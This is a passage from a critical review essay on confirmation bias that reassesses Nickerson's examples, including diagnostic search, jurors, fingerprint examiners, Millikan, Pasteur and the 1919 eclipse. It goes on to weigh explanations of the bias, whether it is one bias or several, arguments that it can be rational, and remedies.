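As a group, the psychiatrists asked for more items against their first diagnosis (4.6 on average) than in favour of it (3.8). The paper is nevertheless used as evidence that psychiatrists show confirmation bias, a reading its title encourages. A difference of one item was enough to put someone in the top or bottom row, so a few of the ten psychiatrists in the top row may be there by chance. Medical students were more evenly split, with 25% searching for confirmation and 31% for disconfirmation. Less experienced psychiatrists were more likely to search for confirmation.

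The confirming searchers did much worse, but they were so few that they made only 7 of the 31 wrong diagnoses. Mendel and colleagues did not assign anyone to a way of searching, so these ten may have differed from the others in other ways. The materials also favoured people who searched for disconfirmation, because the details on that side contained the strong evidence. The 15 psychiatrists who read equally from both sides and still diagnosed depression are harder to explain. They may have interpreted what they read in favour of their first guess, but the experiment did not measure how they interpreted it.

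The task probably matters too. Clinicians who have to think up their own questions tend to produce more confirming ones, whereas these psychiatrists were shown six contrary items. One would expect this if the bias comes more from failing to think of alternatives than from avoiding them.

### Jurors and fingerprint experts

Judges tell jurors to keep an open mind until they have heard all the evidence. Nickerson doubts that they can, because mock jurors often favour a verdict early and juries usually return the verdict they first leaned towards. He admits that the first verdict may have been right in most cases. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that a real jury's first ballot usually predicts its verdict, but the jury takes that ballot after hearing the whole case, so the finding does not show that jurors misread evidence during the trial.

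Pennington and Hastie's memory experiment is better evidence, because jurors cannot have based their verdicts on statements that nobody had made. Some may have been guessing, since an unsure juror will naturally pick whatever agrees with their account of the events. But a juror who presents such a guess as a memory during deliberations still adds evidence that was never given at trial. The experiment does not show how often this changes a verdict, because these jurors had already chosen theirs.

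Later research tested experts who supply evidence to courts. In 2006 Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case some years earlier. They told the examiners that the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly linked an American lawyer to the Madrid train bombings. Three examiners now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original judgement. The sample was very small, but each examiner judged the same prints both times and so served as their own comparison. The examiners had no obvious stake in the answer, so the result closely resembles the unmotivated bias found in laboratory studies.

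### Scientists who threw out results

The mathematician George Pólya thought that scientists, unlike other people, look for cases that conflict with their conjectures. Nickerson gives exceptions, including Robert Millikan, who won a Nobel Prize partly for measuring the electron's charge with oil drops. According to Nickerson, Millikan published only 58 of his 107 observations and left out "those that did not fit his hypothesis".

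Millikan left out many drops, but wrote in his 1913 paper that he had not selected them. The physicist Allan Franklin reanalysed the notebooks in 1981 and found that restoring the missing drops hardly changes the value of the charge and mainly makes the result less precise. Goodstein (2000) argued in *In Defense of Robert Andrews Millikan* that Millikan's disputed statement referred only to drops with a complete series of measurements.

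Nickerson's summary is therefore misleading, since most of the omitted drops did not threaten Millikan's hypothesis. Some suspicion remains, because Millikan often calculated a result before deciding whether to use it, and his notebooks contain comments on how good or bad the results looked. He knew he was leaving drops out, so any unwitting bias would have been in looking harder for faults in runs whose results he disliked. We cannot tell from the published total of 58 drops whether he did this.

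Nickerson, citing a 1974 paper by John Farley and Gerald Geison, says that Louis Pasteur refused to accept or publish experiments that seemed to show life arising spontaneously, because he assumed they must be flawed. Farley and Geison thought Pasteur's politics and religion had influenced him. The historian Nils Roll-Hansen replied in 1979 that Pasteur had good experimental reasons for his position.

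The two kinds of result in this dispute also deserve different weights. If microbes grow in a boiled flask, life may have arisen there, but microbes may also have got in or survived the boiling. Growth is likely either way, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A flask that stays clear for months is much harder to explain if life arises readily in such broth. Pasteur was therefore entitled to distrust the flasks that went cloudy, and biologists later found that some bacterial spores do survive boiling. Withholding those results is harder to defend, because it prevented other scientists from judging them.

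Nickerson also lists great scientists who rejected ideas that turned out to be right. Galileo would not accept that the moon causes the tides, and Lord Kelvin never accepted that atoms have parts. This selection is flawed because it leaves out scientists who rejected ideas that turned out to be wrong. Nickerson later quotes the physicist John Ziman's estimate that 90% of what physics journals publish is false. If that is even roughly true, a scientist who resists new ideas will usually be right.

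Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff studied measurements of physical constants, so their evidence does not depend on picking famous mistakes. They found that physicists measuring constants such as the speed of light had repeatedly reported margins of error that later proved too small. They suggested that the physicists had overlooked sources of error, which fits the laboratory finding that people struggle to think of reasons why they might be wrong.

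### The 1919 eclipse

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted that the sun's gravity would bend starlight passing its edge by 1.75 arcseconds, or about a two-thousandth of a degree. Newton's theory predicted half as much. British astronomers tested this during an eclipse in 1919 and announced that Einstein was right. Nickerson says the error in their measurements was as great as the effect, and that Arthur Eddington used Einstein's theory to decide which photographs to count. He took the first claim from Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* and the second from *The Golem*, a popular book by the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch.

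Nickerson mentions only the expedition to West Africa, where Eddington photographed the stars through cloud from the island of Príncipe. A second team used two telescopes under clearer skies at Sobral in Brazil. Staff of the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured that team's photographic plates for Einstein's centenary in 1979.

| Telescope | Bending found in 1919 (arcseconds) | Remeasured in 1979 |
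|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Sobral, astrographic | 0.93 or 1.52, depending on the method | 1.55 ± 0.34 |
| Príncipe, astrographic | 1.61 ± 0.45 | Plates lost |

Hawking's claim is wrong. The error in the best measurement was about a tenth of the effect, and the Newtonian value was six standard deviations from the measured one. Kennefick (2007), in *Not Only Because of Theory*, suggests that Hawking had heard about the remeasurement and wrongly assumed that it had discredited the original results. Two astronomers, one of whom had initiated the remeasurement, objected to the claim in print in 1989, nine years before Nickerson repeated it.

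The astronomers are accused of bias because they disregarded the main result from the astrographic telescope at Sobral, which was close to the Newtonian value. Kennefick shows from their letters that Eddington almost certainly did not make this decision. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, oversaw the analysis of the Sobral plates at Greenwich, and Eddington learned the results by post. Dyson had been sceptical about relativity and wrote afterwards that the result was "contrary to my expectations". In a draft of the report, he averaged the results from the two Sobral telescopes and got 1.83, close to Einstein's prediction. Eddington objected, partly because the average came "so near the truth". The phrase shows that he believed Einstein was right, but if he had been bending the data towards Einstein's prediction, he would have kept the average.

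The astronomers also had a physical reason for distrusting the telescope. It had lost focus during the eclipse, and they had reported this before anyone measured the plates. A change of focus can alter the scale of a photograph, which shifts the stars much as gravity does. In principle one can tell the two apart, because a change of scale moves the outermost stars most and gravity moves the innermost most, but this is difficult with a few blurred stars. The Greenwich team got 0.93 when they estimated the scale from the blurred plates and 1.52 when they assumed it had not changed, and they published both figures. The second is almost exactly what the 1979 team found with better equipment.

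The story of bias first appeared in a 1980 paper by the philosophers of science John Earman and Clark Glymour, who thought the rejected plates were about as good as Eddington's. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*, trace this judgement to a statistical mistake. Earman and Glymour treated the spread of the rejected Sobral results, 0.48 arcseconds, as the total uncertainty and compared it with the total uncertainty for Príncipe. The spread at Príncipe was only 0.22, and the Sobral figure left out the focusing problem that had made the astronomers reject the plates. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody also combined the data from all three telescopes in several standard ways. Each result was slightly above Einstein's value, so rejecting the plates had not decided the outcome.

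Some doubts remain. The philosopher Samuel Schindler argued in 2013 that Kennefick's defence does not answer Earman and Glymour, though he wrote before the recalculation. Kennefick accepts that Eddington's enthusiasm may have led him to extract a result from cloudy plates that another astronomer would have thrown away. But measurements from the 4-inch telescope in Brazil rule out the Newtonian value even without the Príncipe data. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody list Nickerson's review among the works that repeated the story. Nickerson had accepted it from two popular books whose account suited his argument, which lends some weight to his suspicion that the review is itself an example of the bias.

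### Whether stubbornness helps science

Nickerson does not think the bias always harms science. One of his examples is Johannes Kepler, who believed that the five regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron, fitted exactly between the orbits of the six known planets, and was delighted when the numbers seemed to work. The idea was wrong, but Nickerson argues that the same faith in a mathematical order kept Kepler calculating for 22 years, until he found the three correct laws of planetary motion.

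Kepler's faith may well have kept him at work, but it did not give him the laws. Although his stubbornness about the question resembles confirmation bias, he was unusually strict about the evidence. He gave up a circular orbit for Mars that agreed with most of the observations, because it was wrong by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon.

Geologists had a reasonable objection to Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift when he proposed it in the early 20th century, because he could not identify a force strong enough to move continents. They rejected the theory, and later writers have often mocked them for it. Miriam Solomon, a philosopher of science, accepted that they were also protecting their existing beliefs. When the evidence for drift improved, geologists who had published little were the most likely to change their minds, perhaps because they had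 less invested in the old view. But Solomon argued that bias on both sides had spread research over rival theories, and that this moved the debate forward.

Solomon's argument is about geologists as a group. If all of them had followed the balance of the evidence in 1920, few would have worked on continental drift, and the later case for it might have taken longer to build. Nickerson notes that Solomon did not claim that only bias could have divided the work so well. Scientists could also agree to pursue different theories without believing in them. Nickerson leaves open whether geology would have moved faster that way, and one episode cannot settle the question.

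Conservatism also protects science from false discoveries. Nickerson mentions polywater, a supposed new form of water that occupied hundreds of research projects from the 1960s before scientists abandoned the idea. He also reports Michael Mahoney's finding that scientists were less critical of an invented study when it supported the dominant view in their field. Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom suggested that this might be sensible if studies that contradict a well-supported view are more often badly done. Mahoney's experiment did not measure how often such studies are badly done.

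Nickerson's strongest argument is that science does not need unbiased scientists, because scientists are highly motivated to prove one another wrong. Millikan, for example, thought Einstein's theory that light consists of particles was untenable and spent ten years trying to refute its predictions. His failure supported the theory better than a friendly experimenter's results could have.

This kind of correction needs a rival who cares enough to check and has access to the data. The 1919 astronomers published their measurements, so anyone could have repeated the calculation. Even so, Earman and Glymour's mistake went uncorrected for 40 years until Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody explained it.

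## Explanations, and whether the bias is always an error

Nickerson considers several explanations for confirmation bias, but none covers all the forms he describes. Psychologists need an explanation if they want to predict or reduce the bias, though rival scientists can correct a biased colleague without knowing what caused it.

### Wishes and limited attention

People find it easier to believe what they would like to be true. Nickerson points out that even if people tend to rate desirable claims as more probable, this does not prove that wishes cause beliefs, since desirable claims may be true more often. He still thinks there is strong evidence that wishes have some influence, and mentions how readily people fall for promises of quick wealth.

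Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, explained how a wish could have this effect even though people can't simply decide what to believe. She argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion search their memories for facts and rules that support it. A man who wants to think he is a safe driver will recall his years without an accident more easily than his near misses. But he also needs a justification that seems reasonable to him, and he may not find one if he has had three crashes in a year.

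Kunda's account fits myside bias and the harsh treatment of unwelcome studies. It fits the triplet task less well, because the students had little reason to prefer one rule to another. Nisbett and Ross thought psychologists had been too quick to find self-serving motives in their participants, and suggested that this was itself a case of favouring a theory over the evidence.

Doherty and Mynatt's view is that people can think about only one hypothesis at a time, which could produce the bias without any motive. A wrong hypothesis often makes some correct predictions, and each correct prediction gives a person less reason to look for another hypothesis. This explains pseudodiagnosticity and much of the behavior seen in the triplet task. It does not explain why Edwards and Smith's participants scrutinized unwelcome arguments so closely, because they were paying plenty of attention to the other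 side.

Derek Koehler argued in 1991 that merely supposing a hypothesis to be true raises confidence in it. The supposition affects how people see the problem, how they interpret evidence and where they look for more, and they cannot fully undo these effects when they consider an alternative. In an experiment by Stephen Hoch, people who listed reasons for expecting an event before reasons against it thought the event more probable than people who listed the reasons against it first. In another experiment, people asked to estimate one basketball team's chance of winning the championship gave higher estimates than people who had not focused on a single team, and were more willing to bet on it. The question contained no information about the team, so the increase was an error however much they knew about basketball.

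Koehler proposed that supposing a claim is true makes people more confident in it, which helps to explain overconfidence and belief persistence. But people often suppose an opponent's claim is true in order to attack it, and they seldom end up believing it.

In some of Nickerson's examples, the evidence itself is one-sided. Colleges that admit only applicants with high scores never learn how the others would have done, so nothing contradicts the belief that only high scorers succeed. Thomas Gilovich pointed out that when a fortune teller's prediction comes true, the event reminds the client of it, but a prediction with no date never visibly fails. A fair-minded person could reach the wrong conclusion in these situations, so such errors do not require any bias in how people treat evidence.

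### Costly mistakes and schooling

James Friedrich argued in 1993 that people care more about avoiding serious mistakes than about finding the truth. He imagined an employer who suspects that extroverts make the best salespeople, checks only extroverts, finds that they sell well, and hires only them. If 80% of extroverts sell well, most of her recruits will succeed. She has not shown that extroverts are best, since 90% of introverts might sell well, but she has mostly avoided hiring poor sellers, which was her aim.

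Barry Schwartz similarly suggested that participants in rule-discovery tasks may be trying to get as many "yes" answers as they can, because repeating what has succeeded before usually works well.

These accounts justify actions better than beliefs. A walker who is 95% sure that a mushroom is safe should still leave it alone, but she has no reason to conclude that it is poisonous. Likewise, Friedrich's employer may reasonably hire only extroverts, but the cost of a bad hire does not justify believing that introverts cannot sell.

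Nickerson also suspects that schools strengthen the bias by asking students to give reasons for their opinions without asking for reasons against them. This practice could contribute to myside bias, and the suggestion fits Baron's finding that many people prefer one-sided arguments. But Nickerson cites no comparison of students taught in different ways, and this kind of teaching is unlikely to explain how people test number rules.

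Nickerson concludes that motives and cognitive limits probably both matter, and that each can work through the other. Kunda describes how a motive can bias what people recall. Conversely, someone who has considered only one hypothesis may become attached to it and start to defend it. This conclusion is sensible but hard to test, because almost any result would fit it.

### One bias or several

If the forms of the bias have different causes, a person prone to one may not be prone to the others. In *On a generality of confirmation bias*, a conference chapter published in April 2024, Teovanović and Berthet tested this on 200 people in France. They made three tasks from each of three puzzles (the triplets, the four cards and the questions about an interviewee's personality). The tasks measured which tests people chose, which evidence they thought informative, and which results they remembered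 seeing.

Participants chose confirming options 69.1% of the time and disconfirming options 48.1% of the time. They showed the bias on all but two of the nine tasks, which were weighing and remembering evidence about the interviewee. The bias was strongest when they chose tests.

The average correlation between tasks was only .22, so one score typically accounts for about 5% of the variation in another. The correlation is low partly because some tasks measured people unreliably. A rough correction for this raises the average to about .3, which is still modest.

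Teovanović and Berthet then compared statistical models of the scores. A model with three correlated biases, in searching, weighing and remembering, fitted better than a model with one general bias. Adding a general bias to the three did not significantly improve the fit. They concluded that "confirmation bias" is an umbrella term for related but fairly independent biases.

Berthet, Teovanović and de Gardelle (2024) seem to have found the opposite, judging by their title, *A common factor underlying individual differences in confirmation bias*. They also gave 200 people nine tasks based on the same three puzzles. The page *confirmation bias 2 4 6 task* in an online inventory of tests attributes a three-item triplet task to their paper, the same number of items as in the chapter. The chapter and the paper very probably use the same data, although neither the chapter nor the paper's abstract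 mentions the other, so they should not count as independent studies.

The two conclusions differ mainly because they rest on different meanings of "common factor". Berthet and his co-authors found that scores for the same process on different puzzles correlated more strongly than scores for different processes on the same puzzle. They took this as a sign that the tasks measure a real confirmation bias and not just reactions to particular puzzles. Teovanović and Berthet asked whether searching, weighing and remembering share a single bias. Both conclusions could be right, because people could be consistent in how they weigh evidence across puzzles without being equally biased in what they remember. The average correlations in the chapter show how small the differences are.

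| Pair of tasks | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same process, different puzzles | .30 |
| Same puzzle, different processes | .26 |
| Different processes and different puzzles | .16 |

The weighing tasks, which had an average correlation of .46 with one another, account for much of the top row. The search tasks had an average correlation of only .20 with one another, slightly less than with weighing tasks from other puzzles (.23). The evidence for a separate search bias is therefore weak.

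The results also do not rule out a general bias. Teovanović and Berthet tested a model in which the general bias affected each task directly. A model in which a general tendency worked through the three specific biases would normally fit exactly as well as a model with three correlated biases, because it can reproduce any ordinary set of three positive correlations.

Correlations across people are also limited evidence about causes. If everyone were equally unable to consider more than one hypothesis at a time, this limit could cause the bias in all nine tasks without making people's scores on the tasks correlate.

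Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, apply a shared process of this kind well beyond Nickerson's examples. They propose that many biases psychologists study separately combine a basic belief with a tendency to process information in ways consistent with that belief. For example, people who believe they see the world correctly will tend to think that others are more biased than themselves, and that a balanced news report is slanted against their side. They argue that people process information this way even when they have no stake in the conclusion.

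Their proposal is economical but so flexible that it is hard to refute. They list many ways of protecting a belief, including ignoring evidence, discrediting it and reinterpreting it, and it is usually possible to think of a belief that matches a known bias. A better test would be to weaken one basic belief and see whether all the biases that are supposed to depend on it shrink.

### The case that the behaviour is rational

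Calling a behaviour an error implies that there was something better to do. Jess Whittlestone argued in her doctoral thesis that confirmation is not necessarily a bias. She complained that researchers often fail to state what standard of rationality people violated or what better judgements would look like. Psychologists also use the word "bias" loosely, as Hahn and Harris (2014) discuss. It can mean a mere leaning in one direction or a systematic departure from accuracy.

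The argument that the behaviour can be rational has three premises:

1. Treating evidence in a certain way is an error only if the person could have done better.
2. People have limited time and memory, and they have goals besides finding the truth.
3. Given those limits and goals, favouring one's present beliefs is sometimes the best policy available, or close to it.

Few psychologists would dispute the first two. The third is controversial, and its defenders have different kinds of behaviour in mind.

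Nickerson gives three reasons for keeping a belief when one first meets evidence against it. Most beliefs that matter to people have evidence on both sides, so a single contrary fact seldom settles the question. People may have good reasons they cannot list on demand, because they formed the belief over many years. And giving up a true belief may be worse than keeping a false one.

The first reason is sound, but it does not justify ignoring the contrary fact. Someone who is 99% sure of a claim, and finds evidence five times as likely if the claim is false, should still believe it, but with about 95% confidence. The second is a good reason not to give in to every clever opponent, although people whose reasons were always bad can use it too. The third has the same weakness as Friedrich's argument, since the consequences of a mistake are more relevant to deciding what to do than to deciding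 what is true.

Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024), in *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*, defend a wider range of behaviour. They start from the sensible habit of judging a message and its source together. If a friend says that Elvis Presley is outside, one should doubt the friend. Their model assumes that people take messages one at a time and revise their opinions of both the claim and the source after each one. It also assumes that between messages they forget how the two opinions depend on each other.

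This forgetting departs from Bayes's rule, but Pilgrim and colleagues argue that some of it is unavoidable. Storing 300 yes-or-no beliefs separately would take 600 numbers, but keeping track of every combination of them would take about 10⁹⁰, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Suppose, using their figures, that reliable sources are right 75% of the time and unreliable ones 50%. A woman thinks any new source is equally likely to be either kind. She has no opinion on a claim, then hears five messages for it from one source, followed by five against it from another.

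| Her confidence in the claim | If she remembers how her opinions depend on each other | If she forgets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After five messages in favour | 89% | 94% |
| After five messages against | 50% | 81% |

The woman who forgets is in effect counting some evidence twice. She trusts the first source more because it agrees with her growing belief, and then believes the claim more because a trusted source supports it. When the second source disagrees, she is confident enough to dismiss it as unreliable. Pilgrim and colleagues show that the same process can make people judge unwelcome evidence harshly and become more extreme after reading mixed evidence. With an added assumption about how people choose sources, it also makes them prefer sources that agree with them.

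If the model is right, people should show less bias when they consider all the evidence at once. In an experiment by Kurt Carlson and colleagues, participants who saw restaurants' features one at a time favoured the restaurant whose best feature came first, but those who saw each restaurant's features together on a page did not. David Redlawsk found something similar in a simulated election. Negative information about a favoured candidate raised the candidate's rating among people who judged as they went along, but lowered it among people who expected a memory test and knew they would have to justify their choice. However, the second group also had more reason to be accurate. And to reproduce the first group's rise in the model, Pilgrim and colleagues had to assume that unreliable sources are wrong more often than right.

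Pilgrim and colleagues show that a shortcut that saves mental effort can produce the bias, but not that it is the best such shortcut. They note that people could remember some connections and forget others. Remembering which source an important belief came from would take little memory and prevent much of the damage.

Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, defend the bias only in the choice of sources, such as which newspaper to read about future energy prices. In their model, a person picks sources to minimise the chance of choosing the wrong hypothesis out of two. The model uses the mathematics of quantum probability, in which the order of two pieces of evidence can matter, but does not require quantum physics in the brain. The best source is neutral when the hypotheses are equally likely, and closer to one of them the more confident the person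 is in it.

Someone who follows this policy needs to remember only the latest answer, because earlier answers have influenced the choice of source. The chance of error also falls quickly. With the hypotheses used in the paper's illustrations and even starting odds, it is 31% after one piece of evidence, 13% after five and 5% after ten. The policy's advantage over an unbiased searcher is less impressive than it looks, because Brody and colleagues give that searcher a single weak source, which answers yes 58% of the time under one hypothesis and 47% under the other.

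The ideal searcher in this model also behaves quite unlike the people in Nickerson's review. The source closest to a hypothesis always answers yes if the hypothesis is true, so a no would refute it. Even before the searcher reaches that extreme, one contrary answer is enough to change her mind, lowering her confidence in a hypothesis from 90% to 8% in the same example. The model therefore supports choosing sources likely to agree only for people who will take it very seriously when those sources disagree. Brody and colleagues add that the model assumes no source is trying to deceive.

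Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to evaluate others' arguments. If each member of a group makes the best case for one view and the group then compares the cases, nobody has to think of every objection alone. On this account, the bias can help the group even when it misleads the individual.

Groups do often reason better. According to *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, one study found that 9% of people solved the four-card task alone and 70% in groups, and another found 20% and 63%. Some improvement is inevitable, because a group needs only one member who sees the answer and can explain it. If the groups had five members, about 38% of them would solve the task for this reason alone in the first study, and 67% in the second. Discussion therefore seems to have helped beyond this in the first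 study but perhaps not in the second. Neither result shows why reasoning evolved.

Mercier and Sperber's theory also predicts that the bias occurs only in reasoning. Michel and Peters (2020) argue that it occurs outside reasoning too, which undermines much of the theory's support. Brody and colleagues cite studies that found confirmation biases in animals, which do not exchange arguments. A group whose members already agree gets little of the benefit, because nobody argues for the other side.

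### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

These defences are much less convincing when people keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was fictitious. The participants who had judged suicide notes did this with beliefs about their own ability. In 1980 Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave people fictitious data suggesting that courageous firefighters were more successful, and many also kept believing this after the researchers revealed that they had made up the data.

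Invented data have a likelihood ratio of 1, so confidence should return to its original level. Nickerson's reasons for caution do not apply here, because the participants had not built up the belief over many years, knew where it came from, and had nothing obvious to lose by giving it up.

Pilgrim and colleagues' model could explain the result, since a person who forgets that a belief depends on a source will not correct the belief when the source turns out to be worthless. But the participants had only just seen the data that the researchers were telling them about. If they failed to connect their belief to those data, the model would explain their mistake but would not make it reasonable.

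Nisbett and Ross's explanation, that people still have the reasons they thought of in the meantime, only partly excuses their persistence. The participants had looked for those reasons because of the false data, and could probably have explained the opposite result just as easily, for example by saying that reckless firefighters get hurt. Although Nickerson defends a good deal of stubbornness, he accepts that people in such experiments persist "beyond reason".

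### Remedies

Nickerson hopes that knowing about the bias will make people more cautious, but he has better evidence that it helps to ask them to think of reasons they might be wrong. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment with two kinds of instruction. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased had little effect. Asking them whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite made their judgements much more even-handed. This suggests that even people who want to be accurate need a way of bringing the alternative to mind.

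A later experiment applied a similar idea to number triplets. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task* reports that people did better when they thought in opposites. For example, someone who suspects that the steps between numbers must be equal might try a triplet with unequal steps.

Nickerson warns that correcting the bias may do harm if the bias protects people from a worse mistake. The employer in Friedrich's example could learn more by hiring some introverts at random, but she would lose money on any who could not sell.

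It is also uncertain whether the effects of training last when nobody reminds people to use it. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge tested this in 2019 with 290 graduate students, who received one training session either before or after working on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The students did not know that the case was a test of bias. Those trained beforehand were less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. The course timetable determined who trained first, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one, but it is better evidence of practical benefit than another laboratory puzzle would be.
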